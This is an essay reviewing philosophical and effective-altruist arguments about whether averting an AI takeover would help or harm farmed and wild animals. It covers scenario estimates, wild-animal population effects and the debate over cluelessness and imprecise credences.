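Dickens used to expect that it would have such values. Ten years ago he thought a solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, would look like coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. An AI built this way would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Dickens was fairly confident that humanity would then want to end factory farming and would care about wild animals.

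Today, AI companies train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers and give them written principles to follow. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings as one value among many. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (2026), Dickens says he can't tell how a superintelligence would weigh that value against people's wish to eat meat, and guesses that it wouldn't ban factory farms if its users objected. He isn't sure it should ban them over those objections, because an AI willing to impose its own ethics could cause a catastrophe if its ethics were slightly wrong.

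Humans might instead use AI to work out how to align later AI. Dickens writes that nobody can say now whether that solution would be good for animals, because nobody knows what it will be.

Eckerström Liedholm similarly worries that an AI could lock in today's values before people's concern for animals has the chance to grow. He thinks AGI is most likely to go well for humans if its values are close to those of an average person today, who tolerates factory farms and ignores suffering in the wild. A review of about 70 ethical guidelines for AI found only two that mentioned animal welfare, though the review predates the passage in Claude's constitution. Eckerström Liedholm doesn't want companies to give AI a strong commitment to all sentient beings either. An AI that weighed each copepod, a tiny crustacean, against each human might regard the death of humanity as minor collateral damage.

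His credence that AGI will go well for animals if it goes well for humans is 30%. He started from 50%, as someone with no information might, and went lower because most of the considerations he found were discouraging. Dickens arrived at 70% by dividing the future into five scenarios and estimating how likely animals were to do well in three of them.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance that aligned AI is good for animals |
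|---|---|---|
| Humanity decides not to build superintelligence for now | 15% | 80% |
| AI turns out to take a long time | 15% | 80% |
| Current alignment techniques, or extensions of them, work | 15% | 50% |
| "Nothing ever happens", so his whole framework is wrong | 15% | not counted |
| Misaligned AI kills everyone | 40% | not counted |

In the first two scenarios, people have time to solve alignment properly, with something like CEV. Together they have a probability of 30%, and the three scenarios he counts have 45%, so the chance that aligned AI is good for animals is:

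(30% × 80% + 15% × 50%) / 45% = 31.5% / 45% = 70%

The result depends heavily on the 80% chance that a deep solution would be good for animals. If that chance were only 60%, the total would be 57%. Dickens describes the post as speculation, and its full title ends "now I don't know what to think".

Dickens's 70%, like Eckerström Liedholm's 30%, covers only futures in which humans survive. He explicitly excludes the 40% in which misaligned AI kills everyone, so neither figure measures the effect of averting a takeover.

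Whether an aligned AI is good for wild animals also depends on the baseline. Suppose their welfare is −1000 today, an aligned AI raises it to −300, and a takeover would have wiped out all animals. The aligned AI is then very good for animals compared with today but bad for them compared with the takeover, because −300 is worse than zero. Dickens doesn't say which comparison he has in mind.

Eckerström Liedholm does set a standard, which is that animals' good experiences must outweigh their bad ones, and by a clearly better ratio than today. If a takeover would wipe out all animals, his 30% is roughly the chance that averting it leaves them better off. But if wildlife would survive a takeover with a welfare of −1000, and averting the takeover would raise that to −300, animals would gain 700 units and his standard would still not be met. Neither author estimates how large the gains and losses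 would be.

### Fewer wild animals as a side effect

In Buhler's last route, which he considers the most popular, humans might unintentionally shrink wild animal populations by building on habitats and polluting what remains. This would be a benefit if wild animals' lives are bad.

*Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* (Adelstein, 2025) gives the fullest defence. Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks most wild animals live for about a week and then die painfully. Nearly all wild animals are arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and shrimp, so he asks whether humans will increase or reduce arthropod numbers.

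He takes seriously several reasons to expect an increase. Warm places have more insects, and humans are warming the climate. Species with many offspring recover quickly after a disaster, so environmental damage might eventually favour the animals with the shortest lives.

But Adelstein finds the reasons to think humans will reduce animal suffering stronger, and he is about 65% confident that they will do so in the long run. After the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, ocean plankton communities were unstable for 1.8 million years, and other mass extinctions seem to have reduced the growth of plants and algae, on which animals depend. Productive habitats such as rainforests have more arthropods than harsh ones such as deserts. If there are 10<sup>18</sup> insects and humans alive today reduce that number by 1% for a million years, they prevent 10<sup>22</sup> insect-years of life.

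Much of the fossil evidence concerns the number of species. A commenter on the essay objected that the number of species can fall while the number of animals stays the same, because rare species are the most likely to die out. Adelstein answered that diversity is the best proxy available for the distant past. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* cites the essayist Brian Tomasik's cautious suggestion that humans have reduced wild populations by 5 or 10%. The post also reports finding no good estimates for the smallest animals, such as mites and copepods, and notes that fishing may have increased the number of fish.

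Buhler sees no reason to prefer 65% to 37%, and using 37% would reverse the verdict. Another defender of the route, Vasco Grilo, seems to have decisively changed his mind within a few months.

There is a further difficulty that these defences largely pass over. Shrinking wild populations helps only in comparison with what a takeover would have done to them. Suppose there would be *N* wild animals on a planet left to itself, each with a life worth −*w*. Humans in control would reduce their number by a fraction *r*, and a takeover would wipe them out with probability *x* and otherwise leave them alone. Expected wild welfare is then −(1 − *r*)*Nw* if humans avert the takeover and −(1 − *x*)*Nw* if they don't. The difference is:

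(*r* − *x*) × *N* × *w*

Averting a takeover is therefore good for wild animals only if *r* is greater than *x*. With the 60% chance of extinction from earlier, humans would have to get rid of more than 60% of wild animals, and a 10% reduction is nowhere near enough. (If wild lives are good, everything reverses, and averting the takeover helps as long as *r* is less than 60%.)

Adelstein says that whatever wipes out humans would probably have a catastrophic ecological impact. He uses this to argue that further disruption by humans might be good, but the claim also weakens his case that people worried about wild animals should want humans to stay around. That case can still work for someone who thinks a takeover would spare most wildlife, or that humans will eventually leave very little of it.

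Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect fewer wild animals, extrapolating from the historical decline. They add that even if humans took wildlife to other planets, there would probably be fewer animals per human than today. Buhler replies that the future could differ too much from the past for the extrapolation to hold, and that they give no argument for the claim about other planets.

The second claim wouldn't help much here even if it were true. If humans multiplied a thousandfold and wild animals tenfold, there would be a hundredth as many wild animals per human, but still ten times as many wild animals. The ratio matters to Brauner and Grosse-Holz because they want to know whether a future with humans is good for everyone in it, but only the number of animals matters for the effect on animals.

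Their article is also less reassuring about animals than its title suggests. They built a rough model of a future in which humans much like us settle space. If each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, the expected value is positive because of the happy humans. Using the square root of that number gives animals more weight, and the suffering of wild animals then makes the total negative. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons, for example, counts for a thousandth as much as a human instead of a millionth. They base their favourable conclusion on other arguments, such as that powerful future agents are unlikely to want what we consider bad.

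Five people who set out to criticise the article published a response on the EA Forum. They argued that the value of preventing human extinction depends on whether other life would die out too, which is the difference between the table's upper and lower rows. They also warned that humans might never help wild animals, since many environmentalists oppose intervening in nature, and might instead take wild animals to other planets. Each critic gave a credence that reducing extinction risk is good overall, counting humans as well as animals. These ranged from 30%, for preventing extinction and changing nothing else, to 95%, for preventing extinction by AI.

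### Wildlife on other planets

If humans fill other planets with wildlife, the change in animal numbers would be far larger than that from wiping out all wildlife on Earth. Settlers might bring plants and animals to make a planet habitable, or enthusiasts might seed one with bacteria in the hope that animals eventually evolve. An AI that had taken control would probably have no reason to do either. Averting a takeover could therefore let wild animals become vastly more numerous, which could be the largest harm of all if their lives are bad.

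Humans could shrink Earth's wild animal populations only to zero, but there is no comparable limit on how many other planets they could seed with animals. Eckerström Liedholm draws attention to this asymmetry and thinks it matters especially to people who give suffering more weight than happiness. Even if humans removed every wild animal on Earth, a 10% chance of seeding ten similar planets would add as many in expectation and cancel the benefit.

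*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* finds no reason to expect that animals elsewhere would suffer less than those here, because the first ones would descend from Earth's organisms and natural selection would work on them in the same way. People who hold off on seeding a planet can change their minds later, but once life had spread there, it might be impossible to remove. The paper treats this as a reason to wait, even for those who think wild lives may be good.

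None of this makes seeding likely. Scientists disagree about whether anyone could give another planet a biosphere, and space agencies have so far tried to avoid contaminating other worlds. Dickens's argument from limited resources also counts against giving whole planets to wildlife. Adelstein lists terraforming among the great dangers of the far future, but also hopes that humans guided by a wiser AI might end wild animal suffering on Earth and perhaps on other planets. He is very uncertain, but leans towards expecting the good scenarios to outweigh the bad.

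So a person who thinks that wild lives are bad and that humans will probably shrink wild populations can still expect averting a takeover to harm wild animals, if she gives even a modest probability to large-scale seeding.

### How much humans change

Buhler argues that the importance of wild animals to this question depends on how much humans would *change* their welfare, not simply on how many of them there are. Helping a million wild animals is no better than helping a million farmed animals to the same extent, however many other wild animals there are. He adds that a takeover would probably end farmed animals' suffering completely, whereas humans in control would come nowhere near ending wild animals' suffering. Averting a takeover could therefore do more harm on farms than good in the wild, even if humans do help wild animals.

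Buhler is right to count the difference humans make to wild animals, but a very small difference could be enough to offset the loss to farmed animals. If total wild welfare is −1,000,000 units, an improvement of a thousandth of a percent is worth 10 units, which equals the placeholder for the farmed animals' loss. His contrast also assumes that wildlife survives a takeover. If it doesn't, the difference humans make is the wild animals' entire future welfare, good or bad.

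Suppose, again as placeholders, that if humans avert a takeover, wild animals gain 100 units with probability *p* and lose 100 with probability 1 − *p*. These numbers make the stakes ten times as large as on farms. They also treat all gains and losses as equal in size, although the sizes could differ enormously.

The table of signs can be used to make a rough estimate of *p*. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a takeover wipes out wildlife, a 60% chance that wild lives are bad and a 70% chance that humans shrink wild populations, all independent. Wild animals then gain from averting a takeover if their lives are good and it would have wiped them out (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32), if their lives are bad and humans shrink populations that would have survived a takeover (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.084), or if their lives are good and humans enlarge populations that would have survived (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.024).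 These add up to a *p* of about 0.43. If the chance that wild lives are bad is 40%, *p* rises to about 0.57.

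## Whether unknown effects cancel out and leave the known harm

Averting an AI takeover probably harms farmed animals, and nobody knows whether it helps or harms wild ones. The main argument for the negative verdict adds a third premise, that as far as anyone can tell, wild animals are as likely to gain as to lose, and by as much. If so, the effects on wild animals cancel out in expectation, leaving only the harm to farmed animals, and averting a takeover is therefore bad for animals.

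This argument is appealing because you can use it without knowing much about wild animals. Utilitarians face a general version of the same problem. In *The cluelessness objection*, Chappell (2023) asks whether they can still rely on an action's expected near-term value when its unknown long-run effects, good or bad, are much larger.

### The worked example

Suppose again that farmed animals lose 10 units if humans avert a takeover, and that wild animals gain 100 with probability *p* and otherwise lose 100. All of these numbers are invented. The expected change in animal welfare is:

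−10 + 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 110

This is zero when *p* is 0.55, so averting a takeover is good for animals if *p* is higher and bad for them if it is lower.

| *p* | Wild animals | Farmed animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | −26 | −10 | −36 |
| 0.43 | −14 | −10 | −24 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.55 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.57 | +14 | −10 | +4 |
| 0.65 | +30 | −10 | +20 |

The values 0.43 and 0.57 come from the rough estimates at the end of the previous section. Adelstein's confidence that humans will reduce wild animal suffering is 0.65, and 0.37 is the figure Buhler thought no less reasonable. Strictly, neither is an estimate of *p*, because neither accounts for what a takeover would do to wildlife.

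The cancelling argument corresponds to the row for 0.50. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.43 also judges the effect negative, but more than half of her total of −24 comes from wild animals, so she isn't relying on cancellation.

The loss on farms changes the verdict only if *p* is between 0.50 and 0.55. Below 0.50, averting a takeover would be bad for animals even if nobody farmed them, and above 0.55 it is good for them despite the farms. If farmed animals lose *F* and wild animals stand to gain or lose *W*, the break-even point is 1/2 + *F*/(2*W*). Raising *W* from 100 to 10,000 lowers the break-even point from 0.55 to 0.5005. The more wild animals stand to gain or lose, the more closely the unknown effects must cancel for the loss on farms to change the verdict, and an estimate of "about fifty-fifty" is far too imprecise to show that they cancel that closely.

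The gains and losses also have to be the same size to cancel out. If wild animals could lose 1000 units but could still gain only 100, the total at *p* = 0.5 would be −460.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call someone clueless if she has no non-arbitrary way to say which of two options has better consequences overall. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) argues that unknown effects cancel out in simple cases of cluelessness but not in complex ones.

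One of her simple cases is helping an old lady across the road. This delays you both by a few seconds, and you go on to delay other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and the effects of that change continue for millennia.

These effects don't fade over time or cancel out. If each is as likely to add a unit of value as to subtract one, their total behaves like the gap between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses, which averages about 8 after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000. You therefore can't be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady makes the world better in the end.

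In expectation, though, the unknown effects cancel out. Helping the old lady across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, through an exactly matching chain of accidents. You have no reason to think either chain more likely, so the possibility of a dictator lowers the expected value of both options equally. The only remaining difference is that helping gets her across the road.

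This reasoning relies on some form of the principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal credence if you have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose you know only that a book's cover is a single colour. The cover is either red or not red, so the chance of red seems to be 1/2. But it is also either red, blue, green or one of several other colours, so the chance of red seems to be much smaller.

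Many philosophers therefore reject the principle entirely. Greaves thinks this goes too far, because medical statistics depends on similar reasoning and few of us would reject medical advice. She admits that nobody knows exactly how to restrict the principle, but she thinks it clearly applies to the case of the old lady, where every story has a precise counterpart.

In complex cases, we have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better, different reasons to think the same of the other option, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is paying for mosquito nets. Nets save children from malaria, which probably changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the effect of the population change could be larger than the benefit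 to the children.

The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetric with the arguments that it has too few. Greaves sees no plausible principle requiring equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to her paper, argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, indifference may not even settle what to do about the old lady, and the cancelling argument would be still harder to defend.

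### Which kind are the effects on wild animals?

If the effects on wild animals are a simple case, they cancel and the negative verdict follows. One can defend the view that they are a simple case by matching each hopeful story about these effects with a gloomy one. A commenter on *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)* believes that animals' total welfare has been entirely uncorrelated with people's moral intentions towards them. People who mean well might stop killing animals and help some wild ones, yet end up with a large population living bad lives, while people who are indifferent or hostile to wild animals might limit their spread.

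But *p* depends on the effects of human control, whatever people intend. The same commenter thinks total welfare has changed mostly because of how humans use land. If that is right, human control has systematic effects on wild animals, and we would need to know whether those effects help or harm them.

Another defence is that people are bad at forecasting. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint about the value of the long-term future, collects evidence of this. Philip Tetlock, who spent 20 years studying political and economic forecasts, found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast five years ahead. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* covers only the next two years.

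According to the preprint, if we know nothing about how good or bad the world will be in thousands of years, we should treat good and bad futures as equally likely. The expected value of the long-term future is then zero, so we should decide what to do based on the effects we can foresee. The preprint applies this reasoning to the case for preventing human extinction, but if we are equally ignorant about the effects on wild animals, those effects also have an expected value of zero, which leaves the −10 from farms.

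Poor forecasting is a good reason to distrust a credence of 65%, but it doesn't by itself support 50%. Ignorance supports 50% only if the two possibilities are interchangeable, like the two sides of a coin. We also aren't completely ignorant, since we know, for example, that humans clear forests and that most young fish die.

The table of signs in the previous section provides a better defence. Each row contains one gain and one loss, and which of them applies depends on whether wild lives are good or bad. Suppose you think wild lives are equally likely to be good or bad, and that which they are doesn't affect what humans or AI systems would do. Then *p* is exactly 0.5, however likely you think it is that a takeover would spare wildlife or that humans would shrink its habitats. This is also why the estimates of 0.43 and 0.57, which came from credences of 60% and 40% that wild lives are bad,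 are equally far from 0.5.

That makes the problem much simpler, but the remaining 50% is hard to justify, because the arguments from infant mortality and from the pleasures of wild life are not symmetrical.

The table also assumes that humans change only the number of animals. Deliberately improving wild animals' lives would benefit them, and exposing them to more painful pesticides would harm them, whether their lives had been good or bad before. These effects could move *p* in either direction.

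The case looks complex because some stories become less plausible when we swap the options. Humans who avert a takeover might later carry forests and animals to other planets because they love nature. AI systems that take over are much less likely to do so for that reason. AI systems that take over might also dismantle the Earth for its materials. Humans who stayed in control might do that too, but they would have to move elsewhere first. The story of the dictator, by contrast, is just as plausible after the swap.

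New considerations also turn up one at a time, without an opposing one to cancel them. When someone on the forum argued that underwater noise reduces fish and invertebrate populations by killing some animals and making others less fertile, Buhler asked whether the animals it affects most might have been keeping other populations down, in which case the noise could increase the total number of animals. He also recalled that Vasco Grilo had reversed his best guess about whether helping farmed shrimp is good overall twice in six months, as he revised his view of how farming affects tiny animals in the soil.

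Averting a takeover will also have many simple effects, such as changing which beetles hatch and where it rains next century. We can leave those out of the calculation. But the effects on habitats, on the biosphere after a takeover and on life on other planets look complex, and they are probably much larger than 10 units. The cancelling argument therefore doesn't justify setting *p* at 0.5. The negative verdict could still be right, since good evidence that *p* is below 0.55 would support it without any assumption that effects cancel.

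### Doubling the harm on farms

A small harm can distinguish neutrality from agnosticism just as well as the small bonus did in the resale example. Suppose farmed animals would lose 20 units instead of 10, and nothing else changes. The expected value is now 200*p* − 120. If you had thought the total was exactly zero, the extra harm should convince you that averting a takeover is bad for animals. If the question still seems just as open, you had not judged the total to be zero.

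A similar test applies to the claim that the effects on wild animals cancel. Without farms, only wild animals would count. If their expected gains and losses canceled exactly, the total would be zero, and adding one miserable chicken would make averting a takeover bad for animals. Anyone who finds it absurd that one chicken could settle the matter doesn't really believe that the effects cancel.

The philosophy paper *Hard Choices Made Harder* distinguishes ambivalence from indifference in this way, and discusses a puzzle in which you are ambivalent between two holidays. A coin toss decides which holiday goes into a larger box and which into a regular one, and someone adds $20 to the larger box. However the coin landed, you are ambivalent between one holiday with $20 and the other without. But each box gives you the same chance of each holiday, so it seems you should take the box with the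 $20.

A defender of the cancelling argument could say that the harm on farms should settle the judgment, just as the $20 settles the choice between the two boxes. But the $20 seems decisive because the coin toss makes the boxes equivalent in every other respect. Nothing similar makes wild animals' prospects under humans equivalent to their prospects after a takeover.

An agnostic should stop suspending judgment if the harm to farmed animals is large enough. If farmed animals lost more than 100 units, averting a takeover would be bad for animals even if wild animals were certain to gain. You can infer part of her view of *p* from how much harm would change her mind. If anything over 30 units would be enough, she is treating 0.65 as the highest reasonable value.

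A sceptic could reply that this test only reveals people's psychology. Suppose you can't choose between two houses, and the seller of one takes $100 off the price. You may feel as undecided as before, because $100 is too small to notice compared with everything else. It doesn't follow that you have no best estimate of what each house is worth to you, or that it would be rational not to have one.

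Greaves takes this kind of reply seriously. The orthodox Bayesian view represents rational beliefs as precise probabilities. On this view, you settle on a credence by whatever means and calculate the expected value, and any remaining discomfort has no rational basis. She also observes that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children can have the same structure as her complex cases. Most people live with a bit of arbitrariness in these decisions, and we would worry about someone who was always paralysed by them.

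The sceptic is right that feeling undecided doesn't show that the evidence leaves the matter open. But as Greaves points out, the orthodox view allows people with the same evidence to reach different verdicts. If one person sets *p* at 0.54 and another at 0.56, the first gets −2 and the second gets +2, and neither has necessarily made a mistake. Agnostics take this as a reason to represent *p* by a range instead of a single number.

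### When the expected value is undefined

So far, we have assumed that equally likely gains and losses of the same size have an expected value of zero. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that this assumption can fail when there is no limit to how large the gains and losses can be, and that it may fail for humanity's future.

One of his examples is the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes one toss, you win $2. If it takes two, you lose $2. With three you win $2.67, with four you lose $4, and so on, with wins and losses alternating and eventually growing without limit. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives:

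1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

If you add the terms in this order, the total approaches 0.69. If you add two losses after each win, it approaches 0.35, and other orders can produce any total. Since expected value theory has no rule for choosing the order, the game has no expected value.

A symmetric gamble can have the same problem. In the Agnesi game, the probability density of an outcome worth *v* is 1/(π(1 + *v*²)), so a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of that size. Gains between 10 and 100 contribute about 0.73 to the expected value, as do gains between 100 and 1000 and each tenfold range after that. The gains add up to infinity and the losses to minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined.

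In Wilkinson's speculative model of the future, civilisation spreads through space in clusters that end up too far apart for a disaster in one to reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and the average year in a cluster may be good or bad. Very large totals of value, positive or negative, then remain likely enough to make the expected value undefined. Giving the model any probability above zero is enough to make the expected value of the whole future undefined.

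His subject is the total moral value of the future, but the same problem could arise for animals alone if settlers took wildlife to each new cluster. The cancelling argument would then fail even if good and bad outcomes for wild animals were perfectly symmetric. The expected effect on them would be undefined instead of zero, so subtracting 10 from it wouldn't produce a negative number.

This would make far more than AI safety impossible to judge, so it helps agnostics less than it may seem to. Using expected value alone, you couldn't say that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals are equally good when both choices have exactly the same prospects. Wilkinson considers this absurd and looks for a theory that avoids it.

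One option is to be sensitive to risk, which gives extreme outcomes less than proportional weight. Wilkinson shows that you can instead stay risk neutral by adopting what he calls Invariant Value Theory. You ignore an equal share of probability at the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, calculate the expected value of the rest, and take the value it approaches as the ignored share shrinks to zero. In a symmetric gamble, gains and losses cancel at every stage, so its value is zero. If the effects on wild animals are symmetric, the loss of 10 units on farms makes the overall value negative.

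The theory's ranking of two options can change when you mix each with the same third option in the same proportions, and trimming both ends equally may seem arbitrary. Wilkinson thinks neither objection is enough to reject the theory, and he defends equal trimming because only it gives symmetric gambles the value they intuitively have. He also warns that our real options may be too complicated to compare even with this theory.

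Even if the theory is right, the cancelling argument works only in the very special case where a gamble of this kind is not skewed towards good or bad outcomes. If it is skewed towards good outcomes, a slight increase in its probability is better than any certain, finite benefit, and if it is skewed towards bad ones, the same increase is worse than any certain, finite harm. Averting a takeover would very likely change the probability that wildlife spreads through space, so any skew in how that future goes for animals would outweigh the loss on farms, however large.

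The break-even formula gives the same result, since 1/2 + *F*/(2*W*) approaches 1/2 as *W* grows without limit. Wilkinson doubts that the future's value is exactly symmetric, because he expects future people to try to make their descendants happy and to succeed more often than chance. We can't infer from this which way the prospects of wild animals are skewed, but there is no obvious reason for them to be exactly symmetric either.

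## One probability or a range of probabilities

Anyone who settles on a single value of *p*, the probability that wild animals gain if humans avert a takeover, can get a verdict from the worked example. Even if she is very unsure of her number, the formula 200*p* − 110 is positive or negative unless *p* is exactly 0.55.

Suppose instead she says only that *p* is somewhere from 0.37 to 0.65. The expected change in animal welfare then ranges from −36 to +20, so she has no verdict. She may know just as much about fish and forests as someone who picked 0.51 and reached the negative verdict. They reach different conclusions only because they turn what they know into beliefs differently.

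A single probability is a precise credence, and a range of probabilities is an imprecise one. You can picture an imprecise credence as a committee whose members each hold a precise credence. Someone with such a credence believes only what every member accepts. If the members' values for *p* fill the range from 0.37 to 0.65, they all accept that *p* is below 0.7 but disagree about whether averting a takeover is good for animals.

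Holding a range of probabilities is different from being unsure which probability is right. Someone who thinks 0.37 and 0.65 are equally likely to be right can average them to get 0.51, which gives an expected value of −8 and a negative verdict. If she thinks 0.65 is three times as likely to be right, the average is 0.58 and the verdict is positive. Someone with an imprecise credence doesn't average, because she sees no more reason for one set of weights than for another.

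### When a range still gives a negative verdict

Using a range doesn't make anyone an agnostic automatically. If every value in the range gives a negative result, so does the range.

Let *F* be the loss to farmed animals. Wild animals still gain or lose 100 units, so the expected change is 100(2*p* − 1) − *F*. This rises with *p*, which means that the highest value in the range, *b*, is the hardest test for the negative verdict. If the result is negative at *b*, it is negative everywhere below *b* too. The condition is therefore:

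*F* > 100(2*b* − 1)

| Highest value of *p* in the range | Loss on farms must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 20 |
| 0.65 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 60 |
| 1.00 | 100 |

If the upper end of the range is 0.65, farmed animals would have to lose more than 30 units, three times the placeholder. The lower end doesn't affect this threshold, which is the same whether the range starts at 0.10 or 0.37.

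A positive verdict depends instead on the lowest probability in the range. At 0.37, wild animals lose 26 units in expectation, so the result would be negative even if nobody farmed animals. A larger loss on farms could move a person with this range from agnosticism to the negative verdict, but no reduction in farming could move her to a positive one.

The sizes of the effects could also be ranges, which makes a verdict harder to reach. If the loss on farms is between 4 and 40 units, the condition has to hold even for a loss of 4, so *b* must be below 0.52. If wild animals would either lose 100 units or gain between 100 and 300, even someone who is sure that *p* is 0.45 gets results from −20 to +70.

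### The case against a single number

Buhler objected that only a judgment call separates Adelstein's 65% from 37%. In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* (2025), he describes a judgment call as an intuition that the available evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines.

The essay lists about 15 factors that bear on whether reducing existential risk is good in the long run. Several concern animals in particular, such as when humans will stop farming them, whether humans will take wildlife to other planets and how good wild animals' lives are. Buhler writes that you can argue your own judgment calls on these matters are good ones, but you can't claim that every rational person with your evidence would have to share your verdict. In *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, Buhler (2025) adds that two experts who had considered all the arguments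 could still disagree because they weighed them differently.

Disagreement between experts doesn't show that neither has the right number, so it isn't enough to justify using a range. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on the problem, argues that a belief should be only as precise as the evidence and plausible basic principles make it, and that any further precision is arbitrary. If all you know about wild animals leaves every value from 0.37 to 0.65 equally defensible, writing down 0.51 adds information you don't have. He says he doesn't treat wide ranges as a default, and that the width should depend on the evidence for each question.

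DiGiovanni's full argument, which Chappell (2026) sets out in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, concerns people who want to do what is impartially best for everyone. To prefer one action to another on those grounds, they need some basis for expecting that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no basis for expecting that value to be higher, lower or the same. DiGiovanni thinks our understanding is always this coarse when we consider the impartial good, so these grounds never justify preferring any action to another.

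That conclusion is much broader than an agnostic about AI safety and animals needs. She can reject it for most actions and still think that we understand oceans, insects and planets after an AI takeover too coarsely to reach a verdict.

Andreas Mogensen's paper *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) addresses the same difficulty. Mogensen argues that many of effective altruists' rankings of causes are hard to reconcile with reasonable assumptions about pursuing one's aims under uncertainty. Indirect effects matter enormously and are nearly impossible to predict. If we also accept maximality, the rule that an option is permissible unless another option is better under every probability in the range, we can rule out few options. He concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that fits a long-term outlook without understating the depth of our uncertainty.

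### Outcomes nobody has thought of

An estimate of *p* can include only the possibilities that somebody has thought of. Philosophers call it unawareness when nobody has thought of some of the possibilities. This is worse than ordinary uncertainty, in which you know the possible outcomes but not which will happen.

The table of signs leaves out an important possibility, which is that another civilisation might eventually arrive on a planet that humans no longer controlled. Buhler's essay includes it and gives reasons to expect the newcomer to be better than humans, as well as reasons to expect it to be worse. It would probably be more advanced, and perhaps wiser. But civilisations that spread effectively are the most likely to arrive, and concern for whoever they harm on the way would slow them down. Someone who had carefully worked out a *p* of 0.43 from the table would have to revise it,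 without knowing how many more revisions would follow.

The considerations we know about may be a guide to the ones we don't. The essayist Brian Tomasik gives the example of starting fights with random people on the street. Nearly every consideration we can think of counts against it, so the ones we haven't thought of probably do too. Buhler replies that the considerations we've found aren't a random sample. Our dislike of pointless fights may make us quicker to notice reasons against them, or tribal instincts may make us quicker to notice reasons for them, and we don't know which bias is stronger. He thinks the reason we object to street fights has nothing to do with forecasts of their effects until the end of time.

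If Tomasik's reasoning works, it works best where the known considerations mostly point one way. They do for farmed animals, but for wild animals they point both ways, so extrapolating from them gives no clear direction.

Unawareness is a good reason to distrust a narrow range, but we can't infer from it how wide the range should be. We are unaware of some consequences of everything we do, including ordinary decisions we make without trouble. The agnostic needs to show that the missing possibilities are likely to be large compared with the known ones. The possibility of wildlife on other planets is some evidence for that, since it alone could outweigh everything that happens to animals on Earth.

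### Chappell's defence of best guesses

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks we should use our best judgment instead of suspending it. He made the case in an essay, *It's Not Wise to Be Clueless*, and then in an exchange with Buhler and DiGiovanni that began under Buhler's post in March 2025. As Buhler describes the essay, Chappell thinks we should start out expecting something like reducing existential risk to be good, much as we expect the sun to rise tomorrow.

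In his post, Buhler questioned optimistic longtermism, his term for the view that we can and should improve the far future by helping humanity to survive and flourish. Chappell asked if Buhler was really telling people to be agnostic about whether it would be good or bad for everyone to die. He wrote that if justified beliefs can't rest on judgment calls, we have almost none, because without them we can't even establish that there is a world outside our minds. Preferring simpler hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because it isn't obvious that a universe that popped into existence five minutes ago is more complicated than one with the same five minutes and billions of years before them.

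Buhler answered that he had asked whether these particular judgment calls came from a reliable source, and hadn't rejected judgment calls in general. Chappell thought this inquiry couldn't succeed, because we can't tell which philosophical dispositions are reliable until we know which philosophical beliefs are true. For example, evolution disposed us to think that pain is bad. Since pain *is* bad, that belief is true, and a sceptic who calls its source unreliable is assuming that the belief is false.

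Buhler then asked whether, if the two of them had laid out every consideration and still disagreed about how to weigh them, anything would remain to discuss except whether their judgment calls tracked the truth. "Probably nothing left to discuss, period," Chappell replied. Buhler asked whether it was then arbitrary to keep his own starting points instead of adopting Chappell's. Chappell said that this depends on whether a good reason must be one that everybody can recognise. If it needn't be, he said, each of them can take himself to have good reason for his view, although perhaps only one of them is right, and being that person is partly luck. Buhler said he was glad they had found the crux.

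DiGiovanni's part of the exchange ended less amicably. He argued that a judgment about total welfare across the whole cosmos is an extraordinary claim and must meet a high standard. Chappell replied that high standards don't favour suspending judgment, which is better than forming a bad precise judgment but worse than forming a good one. When DiGiovanni asked why anyone should think such a judgment could avoid being arbitrary, Chappell said he could equally ask why DiGiovanni kept to such wide ranges and ignored reasons for narrowing them. Chappell also thought that a formal method that made people neutral in practice about everyone's death was unfit to guide important decisions. DiGiovanni ended the discussion because he expected them to keep talking past each other, but he added for other readers that Chappell hadn't explained why an intuition about which decisions are good for everyone,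 everywhere and forever should count as evidence.

Chappell returned to the question in August 2026, around the time of the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an event for criticism of DiGiovanni's essays. He now distinguished cluelessness from epistemic difficulty. A question can be so difficult that you have no answer and can't predict what further research would tell you. He argued that being clueless in the philosophers' sense means holding that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable answer, however carefully they looked. He thinks it is far too early to conclude that.

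He also answered the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing how we should arrive at a credence from which credence the evidence warrants. The evidence may warrant a precise credence even if nobody can describe a reliable process for finding it.

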